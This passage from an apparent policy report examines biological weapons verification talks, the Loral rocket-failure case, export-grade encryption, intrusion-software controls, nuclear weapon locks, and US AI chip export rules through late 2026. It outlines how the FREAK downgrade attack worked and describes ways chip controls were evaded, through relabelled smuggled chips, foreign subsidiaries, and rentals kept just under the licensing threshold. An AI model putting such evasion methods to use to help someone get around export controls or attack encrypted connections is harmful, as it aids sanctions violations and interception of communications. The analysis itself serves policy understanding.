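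American politics determined when the negotiations ended. President Clinton had supported a protocol, and George W. Bush's administration rejected it six months after taking office. But resistance came from both parties. George H. W. Bush's administration had blocked negotiations on verification in 1991, and President Obama's administration declined to revive the protocol in 2009.

Other governments might not have agreed even if the United States had stayed in the talks. Ward, who defends the American decision, argues that the talks would have failed anyway because they required consensus. Russia wanted to let only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, authorise investigations. It later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, although defectors had exposed the Soviet programme. Developing countries wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over random inspections, so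 a busy year could have had no random inspections. The Acronym Institute reported suspicions that some delegations had praised Tóth's text only because they expected the United States to reject it.

Of these explanations, the physical differences best account for the lack of routine biological inspections. They do not explain why governments also gave up on declarations and investigations, which would have been useful even without routine inspections. Politics mattered more in that decision, and the United States shared responsibility for it with the countries trying to weaken the text.

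### Biological verification talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use this political opening instead of concentrating on the details.

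American officials held a side event in Geneva that December, where they suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that they said little about verification and submitted no working paper. These uses could still be valuable, but software that analyses these reports cannot detect a laboratory that a government has left out of them.

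The working group missed its deadline that month and scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. In February, its members remained divided over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). They had agreed on about 75 percent of the draft report, at least informally. By the end of the August session, that share had risen to 93.5 percent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

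That percentage overstates how close members were to agreement. The report needs consensus, and members can withdraw their agreement to every paragraph if they cannot agree on the whole report. Most countries broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections, and in August the United States questioned the wording on legally binding measures. Importing countries still wanted a way to challenge refused exports, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most disputed subjects.

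The draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures, and separate bodies to review new science and organise technical assistance. It would not create an inspectorate, even if delegates fully agreed on it. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree on the report that week, so that a conference of the treaty's members could adopt it in 2027. The next conference after that is not due until 2032.

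## Export controls that stood in the way of safety

In the biological weapons talks, importing countries complained that export controls kept useful equipment from them. Such controls can also make people less safe, including people in the country that imposes them, because an engineer who explains why a rocket crashed or how to fix a computer security flaw may be sharing knowledge that the controls restrict.

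### The Intelsat 708 crash

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang with an American-built communications satellite, Intelsat 708. It tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds into the flight. The explosion destroyed a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other estimates reach about 100. This was the third time in 38 months that a Long March carrying an American-built satellite had failed, and insurers refused to cover more launches until outside experts had reviewed the Chinese investigation.

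US companies could send satellites to China for launch, but they needed a separate State Department licence to help improve the rocket. Long March rockets and Chinese long-range missiles share a design. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service history of these exports updated in 2003, the booster of the Long March 3 series also serves as an intercontinental missile. Early in 1996 the State Department had told Loral, the satellite's manufacturer, that its licences for two other Chinese launches did not cover any analysis of launch failures.

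Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, nevertheless agreed to chair the insurers' review, whose members came from Loral, its competitor Hughes and elsewhere in the industry. The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. Lim's committee told them this did not fully explain the flight data and named two other places where the fault could be. Chinese engineers then ran tests, dropped their first explanation and found the fault in one of those places. The committee also recommended stricter quality control and raised concerns about the safety of people at and near the launch site.

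Loral faxed the report to Beijing in May 1996 without a licence. A month earlier, an outside member of the company's security committee had advised managers to show any such report to the State Department first. The government found out when a Defense Department analyst read about the report in a trade newspaper.

Officials disagreed about how much the advice helped China's missiles. A Defense Department office concluded in 1997 that it had significantly improved their guidance and harmed national security, but CIA analysts at the time found no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought any transfers connected with satellite launches had improved the missiles "only incrementally". Government reviewers judged in 1998 that this guidance unit was unlikely to end up in a future missile. They worried more that Chinese engineers had watched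 Western engineers diagnose a fault, because diagnosing faults is a skill they could apply to any rocket.

The help probably sped up repairs and taught Chinese engineers some good habits, without giving China a capability it lacked. It was probably not the only reason China went on to report 28 successful launches in a row. The engineers had their own strong reasons to improve quality after three public failures, and Hughes had given them a more detailed analysis of an earlier crash in 1995.

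Advice that makes a rocket less likely to fall on a village can also make a missile more likely to reach its target, so a licensing officer could not have approved all of the committee's advice as harmless safety information. Some of it, however, was easy to separate, such as advice on keeping villagers away from a launch, which has no military value. Because Loral never applied for a licence, nobody knows whether officials would have made that distinction.

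Loral settled the case in 2002 for $20 million, $6 million of which was for improving its own compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million the next year over 123 alleged violations, including the 1995 analysis.

### Satellites on the munitions list

Congress acted before these cases ended. The Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of commercial communications satellites in 1996, but a 1998 law returned the satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its Cox Report, which concluded that China's acquisition of American technology had harmed national security.

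The law stopped the transfers that worried Congress. By late 2003 China had gone three years without a commercial satellite launch. But the law also treated exports to allies as arms sales, even when they were ordinary parts that a manufacturer had modified for a satellite. A foreign company needed American permission to re-export a satellite containing such a part. Some buyers turned to other suppliers. The French company Alcatel developed a spacecraft free of American parts and doubled its market share to over 20 percent between 1998 and 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. China invested in its own satellite design, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

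Estimates of the damage to American manufacturers vary widely. The Space Review puts their average share of the commercial satellite market at 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) cites a fall in their share of world satellite manufacturing revenue from 63 percent in the late 1990s to 41 percent in 2002–2005, and lost sales averaging $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. A Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Fragile Industry* gave a much steeper drop, from 73 to roughly 25 percent over 15 years, but he was counting exports of satellite components and launches.

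None of these figures isolates the effect of the law, because telecommunications companies also cut their orders after 2000 and many satellite operators belong partly to governments that prefer to buy at home. The Space Review article acknowledges both points but still blames the rules for a significant part of the decline. The bureau's survey supports that view, since the most common effect reported was that firms avoided exporting products on the munitions list, sometimes because they wrongly assumed that officials would refuse a licence.

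The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that keeping commonly available satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". It also found that the 1998 law sent government monitors to the wrong places. They had to watch over a special table in Russia that had held a satellite, even after workers had attached the satellite to its rocket, but did not have to attend discussions in which American and Russian engineers worked out how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

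The two departments could not correct this themselves because Congress had written the satellite rule into law. Congress returned the decision to the president in early 2013, and the rule in the Federal Register (2014) revised the munitions list. Most commercial satellites and many thousands of parts moved back under Commerce Department control, but exports to China still faced a policy of denial. The 2012 assessment had recommended that support for foreign launches stay on the munitions list, so the kind of help Loral gave remained under strict control.

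The United States has not finished fixing the export controls that hinder safety in space. In 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for some software and technology that companies share while writing technical standards for work in orbit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS and DDTC Announce New Rules to Modernize Space-Related Export Controls* reports that officials considered this critical to American participation in space flight safety. A White House policy of 20 August 2026 set a 120-day deadline for further action on space exports, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*.

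### Export-grade encryption and the attacks of 2015

The satellite rules caused most of their harm while they were in force, but the limits on encryption caused problems 15 years after the government had relaxed them.

In the early 1990s, American companies could readily get permission to export mass-market software only if its encryption was weak. The usual limits were 40 bits for the key that scrambles a message and 512 bits for the RSA key used to exchange it securely. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Officials wanted Americans to have strong encryption, but they also wanted the National Security Agency to be able to read foreign traffic.

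Web browsers and servers have to agree on a cipher before they can communicate securely. Netscape, which designed the web's encryption protocol in the mid-1990s, therefore included deliberately weak "export" ciphers for connections with foreign users. Academic researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. When the government relaxed its export limits in January 2000, nobody had to remove the weak ciphers from existing software, and many server operators left them switched on.

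In March 2015 researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited those leftovers:

1. A browser asks a website for a strong RSA connection.
2. An attacker on the same network, such as a public wireless network, intercepts the request and changes it to ask for the export version.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine certificate.
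4. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker, who has already factored that key, can now read the traffic or alter it.

Factoring a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing time. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so one calculation could compromise many connections. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the export cipher, as would 9.6 percent of the million most popular sites. The National Security Agency's public website was also vulnerable.

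A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It used the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, and relied on a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. About 8.4 percent of the top million sites were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute.

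Neither attack is known to have been used in a major crime. An attacker had to control part of the network between the victim and the website, and the researchers had warned software makers before going public. The attacks still endangered the Americans whom the rule was supposed to leave with strong encryption. Whatever intelligence the agency gained from weak foreign ciphers in the 1990s remains secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against that danger.

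Browser makers fixed the bug and began to reject short keys, and the share of trusted servers open to FREAK later fell to 6.5 percent. Old code remained elsewhere, and in March 2016 another team announced DROWN, an attack that used 40-bit export ciphers in an obsolete version of the protocol and threatened a third of all encrypted web servers. The protocol's 2018 version has no export ciphers. Changing the law does not update installed software, so governments could have avoided much of this by requiring companies to remove the weak ciphers when the limits ended.

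### Controls on intrusion software

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers found evidence that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, including Bahrain's. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded in December 2013 by adding "intrusion software" to their common control list. They defined it as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to extract data or make a program run instructions from outside.

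The new entries covered the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, so they did not apply to people who carried an infected phone across a border. But a security researcher who finds a flaw often has to write a small program that exploits it, because the manufacturer may otherwise doubt that the flaw matters. Explaining how that program works can amount to sharing the technology for developing intrusion software.

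The US Commerce Department published its draft version in May 2015, in the same week that researchers announced Logjam. The draft would have required licences for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that could use "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The department received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Under the deemed-export rule, a company might have needed a licence before its engineers could discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Waiting for a licence would have given attackers more time to find the flaw themselves.

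Some of these predictions were probably too gloomy. The European Union had applied the same list since the end of 2014 without visibly shutting down security research, although the American draft was stricter. But uncertainty about the rules could be enough to put people off. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal complications of taking newly discovered flaws out of Japan, which had also adopted the controls.

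The Commerce Department shelved its draft, and American negotiators, advised by security researchers, went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Researchers may now share technical details across borders with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to cover only "command and control", and exempted ordinary updates. Tools for creating and delivering intrusion software stayed on the list. The United States adopted the revised controls in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022.

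Of the cases here, this exemption was the best fix. It depends on the recipient and the purpose, so a researcher can send an exploit freely to the manufacturer but may need a licence to send it to a spyware company. The exemption was also in place before the American rule took effect, because officials had published a draft of the rule and listened to the people it would bind.

The controls did less to stop the spyware trade, because a licence requirement did not help when the government issuing the licences wanted the sale. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and did not revoke it until 2016. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, approved foreign sales by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was later found on the phones of journalists and activists.

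### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, when it feared that a rogue officer or an ally might seize one. It also stood to benefit if the Soviet Union locked its own weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

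In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that political will was enough when officials could explain a device in general terms. More complex technology also required engineers on both sides who knew and trusted one another, because much of the know-how is hard to write down and is closely tied to the design of the weapon.

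The first locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that an official could explain why a country should use them, and roughly how they worked, without disclosing anything about a warhead. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them at a public conference in Michigan in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Later locks sat deep inside the weapon and worked together with its firing circuits, so a full explanation would have revealed how the weapon detonated. American law treats such details as Restricted Data.

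After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories. A 1994 agreement let them exchange information on warhead safety and security, but they could still discuss only unclassified information. The United States also paid for equipment, such as secure railway cars and protective blankets for warheads in transit, which did not require either side to explain a design.

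China and Pakistan received less help. Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, but American officials declined to provide them. The two countries' laboratories did begin working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, but the reaction to the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, ended that programme. The governments later resumed cooperation and opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but official engagement has since broken down. NTI reports that non-government experts from both countries met there in July 2026 to continue the discussions.

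The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was part of the reason the United States did not supply Pakistan with locks for its nuclear weapons. The treaty forbids the United States to help any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons, and American lawyers feared that supplying a lock could count as help. After September 2001 the United States instead spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, training and other security aid for Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officers, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon.

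A government that trusts the locks it receives may also spread its weapons more widely or keep them ready to fire, which could cancel some of the safety gain. Ding's cases don't establish how much sharing improved safety, since Soviet and Pakistani officials had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. The cases do show that the United States could discuss a lock's purpose and basic principle long before its secrecy rules allowed it to discuss the design.

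### Where rivals could cooperate on AI safety

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the locks as a precedent and ask which AI safety work countries such as the United States and China could do together. They identify four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The first two are serious because some safety methods also make a model more useful. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers to make them behave better, which also makes them better products.

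They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could plant a hidden flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one | Governments could push for standards that favour their own companies |
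| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | A partner could use it to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The tests themselves could reveal sensitive weapons knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms a claim a developer has already made, so it need not teach a rival how to build a better model. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Protocols largely record what both sides already know. The two sides could even develop standards for protecting model weights together, provided each company kept its actual defences secret.

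This ranking covers only the risks of cooperation. The benefits were left for later research, but the safest subjects to share may also be the least useful. A common incident form would not show a developer how to fix a dangerous model, just as McNaughton's speech did not give the Soviet Union a working lock. But it could, at little risk, alert one country to a failure that the other had already seen.

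RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It also starts from the nuclear locks, but suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk management and incident reporting. That would largely exclude verification, although rivals would find it hard to trust an agreement without it. RAND still favours early contact between experts, because cooperation in a later emergency may depend on it.

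Academics already do some of this work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. US export rules exempt published research, so working openly avoids some of the legal obstacles. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend openness for security reasons. They suggest that rivals develop verification software in public and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, so that neither side has to trust the other's engineers. Openness would not work for tests of weapons knowledge, because publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon.

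## AI chips: export control by origin of technology, location and user

The chips used to train and run AI models are easier to control than weak encryption software, which was hard to recall because it had been widely copied. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the ones that developers use to train large models, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The chips also have to be delivered physically. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and a large data centre needs thousands of servers. Officials can measure a chip's performance and set a legal limit on it. A buyer who takes a chip apart learns little about how to manufacture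 it, so selling one gives away no more know-how than selling a sealed centrifuge.

Chips are still harder to control than centrifuges because they have thousands of legitimate buyers and because an owner can rent one to a customer abroad without moving it.

### A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan

Many AI chips never enter the United States, so a control on goods leaving American ports would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It affected companies such as Biren, a Shanghai AI chip designer whose chips were manufactured by TSMC.

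In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Biren, another Chinese designer and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 organisations in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) then needed a US licence before sending chips to them. A foundry in Taiwan applies the rule as follows:

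1. It checks how it makes the chip. If a major piece of its equipment is a product of certain US technology or software, the chip can come under US control. Every advanced foundry uses such equipment.
2. It checks the chip and the customer. The rule covers powerful AI chips for any customer, and a much wider range of chips if the customer is a listed designer such as Biren.
3. If the rule applies, the foundry needs a licence from BIS to send the chip to Shanghai, even though the designer, the manufacturer and the chip are all foreign.
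4. If it ships without one, the United States can fine it or cut off its supply of American tools and software.

The rule is a little like a patent claim, because the United States asserts control over a product based on the technology behind it. Unlike a patent, however, the rule applies outside the country that issued it, and it applies even if nobody has infringed anything. TSMC may have paid for every machine and patent licence and still need the US government's permission to ship. The American toolmaker cannot waive this requirement, which has no 20-year limit. A patent owner also generally loses control of an article after selling it, whereas export controls continue to apply when later buyers own it.

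The rule works because foreign factories depend on American suppliers, and it will weaken if they find other suppliers. Other governments can copy it. In October 2025, China announced a similar control on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, then suspended it for a year under a truce with the United States.

A foundry can apply the rule correctly and still be deceived about its customer. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip in an AI processor made by Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in 2020. The chip reportedly matched one TSMC had made for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

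### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the test for links and restricting chips based on performance alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's performance by the official measure. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls, including to the fast memory that AI chips need.

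These rules focused on China and countries that might pass chips on to it. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences worldwide. It would have given the United States and 18 allies almost unrestricted access, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes almost none. Every other country would have had an allowance equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

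Companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain allies could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world, while others could get approval for particular locations. Both groups had to protect the chips against theft and misuse and report on what they held.

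The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Officials' concerns included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The promised replacement did not follow, and the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, with companies unsure which parts still applied.

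That uncertainty may have allowed unlicensed chip exports. Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, according to a Reuters report that Quartz (2026) summarised. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that such subsidiaries had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they were located.

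### Chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

US policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20. In July the government agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's performance by the official measure.

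In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for chips of this class case by case. A chip qualified if its performance score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X met these limits, but Blackwell did not. An independent laboratory had to test the chips first. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists further conditions, including that the computing power exported could not exceed half of what the supplier shipped to customers in the United States.

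This cap protects American buyers from shortages, but it does little to hold back Chinese developers when American demand is growing quickly. If a supplier doubles its American sales, it can also double its sales to China.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips that it could not have imported into China.

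An interim final rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the announcement by BIS (2026). A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

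Morrison Foerster describes the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. Linked data centres count as one if they share work as a single system.
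- The requirement also applies if someone later transfers the chips or puts them to such a use, even if that person had no part in the original sale.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Sales to companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports them.
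- Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, although it can still order a developer to obtain a licence for a particular model. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

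Stan reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exempts a large commercial use, but the same chips can also train a language model, so a data-centre operator may have to find out what its customer is running. The customer may regard that information as a trade secret.

The rule still depends on controlling chip shipments rather than rentals. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's future chips, but its power over chips that arrived lawfully years ago is less certain. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by extending export control law to remote access. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expected it or something similar to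 advance.

Another gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). No chip leaves the country, so a rule about exports does not apply.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (number of bits in each number)

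The 2 is there because engineers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip works at several levels of precision, its TPP is the highest result. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but the chip reaches it only when it can skip half the numbers because they are zero, and the official measure excludes this speedup.

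The threshold would be reached by about 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,800), which is 95 servers with eight chips each, or by about 330 of the newer B200 chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small for a data centre but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company renting 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months, though it would need more time for the experiments beforehand. It could also rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites. Chips spread out this way would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

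### Evidence on smuggled and rented chips

*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, controlling direct sales alone left the largest gaps open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China.

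Some smuggling is well documented. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand.

Estimates of the total are much less certain. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, so this is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Their figure comes from a private database, but they also publish some trade statistics, which show that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China.

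Legal sales through a country such as Malaysia could account for part of that ratio, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, though they acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers. They believe that even more chips reach China through re-exports from the United States.

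Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it can be to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. According to Grunewald, it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, while Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals. American officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China, but the rental business alone would have given it a lawful reason to buy in bulk. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) describes a $7.5 billion gap in chip sales that suggests there were other intermediaries.

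The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks had reportedly frozen loans for some projects. It is too early to know whether the trade has stopped or will move to countries the rule does not name.

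### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. According to Leong, DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot had more money by late 2026 than they could spend on the computing power available to them.

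In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The controls may explain part of the gap, but American companies were already ahead in 2022 and have spent far more. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by using smuggled and rented chips and by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence about whether strict controls work, because it was trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023.

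Huang has argued that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia now buy from Huawei, and their orders fund improvements to Huawei's chips and software. The Chinese government has contributed to this shift by discouraging companies from buying even the chips that Washington allows.

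Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in this argument, and China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. Huawei also struggled to meet demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

Whether chip controls delay China's switch to domestic chips or speed it up depends largely on controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Restricting chips creates customers for Huawei, while restricting the machines limits how many chips Huawei's manufacturers can produce. Chip controls alone would probably become self-defeating within a few years. Adding machine controls lets the United States delay the switch for longer, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, to keep similar controls.

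A delay reduces catastrophic risk only if someone uses it well. An American company with a lead of several months can hold back a dangerous model without a Chinese competitor overtaking it, but the chip rules do not require companies to do this. The rules also do not address accidents or misuse involving models trained in the United States. If the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to keep China behind, it may be less willing to negotiate over shared dangers.

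### Duties that continue after delivery

Some obligations still apply after a chip reaches its destination. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese importer must screen its customers to prevent military users and blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The exporter must describe those checks to BIS and list the intended remote users in certain countries, including China. The November rule added a requirement to get a licence before changing a chip's use.

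These obligations concern who uses the chips. They do not require an operator to test models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or stop a training run that goes wrong. The Diffusion Rule would have added protection against theft but no testing. Officials had weapons of mass destruction in mind when they wrote it, but they saw the danger as coming from the wrong customer and did not address the risk that an approved customer might help to create such weapons by mistake.

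Even the existing obligations are hard to check, because no inspectors stay with the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Location checks could reveal that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but they would not show what it was computing.

Under the current rules, a data centre in Malaysia could meet every condition while an approved customer trained a model that could help someone design a pathogen. BIS could attach more conditions to its licences, and a company that needs new chips every year has a strong reason to accept them. Belfield's proposed chip agreement relies on the same leverage.

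## Export orders used to restrict AI models

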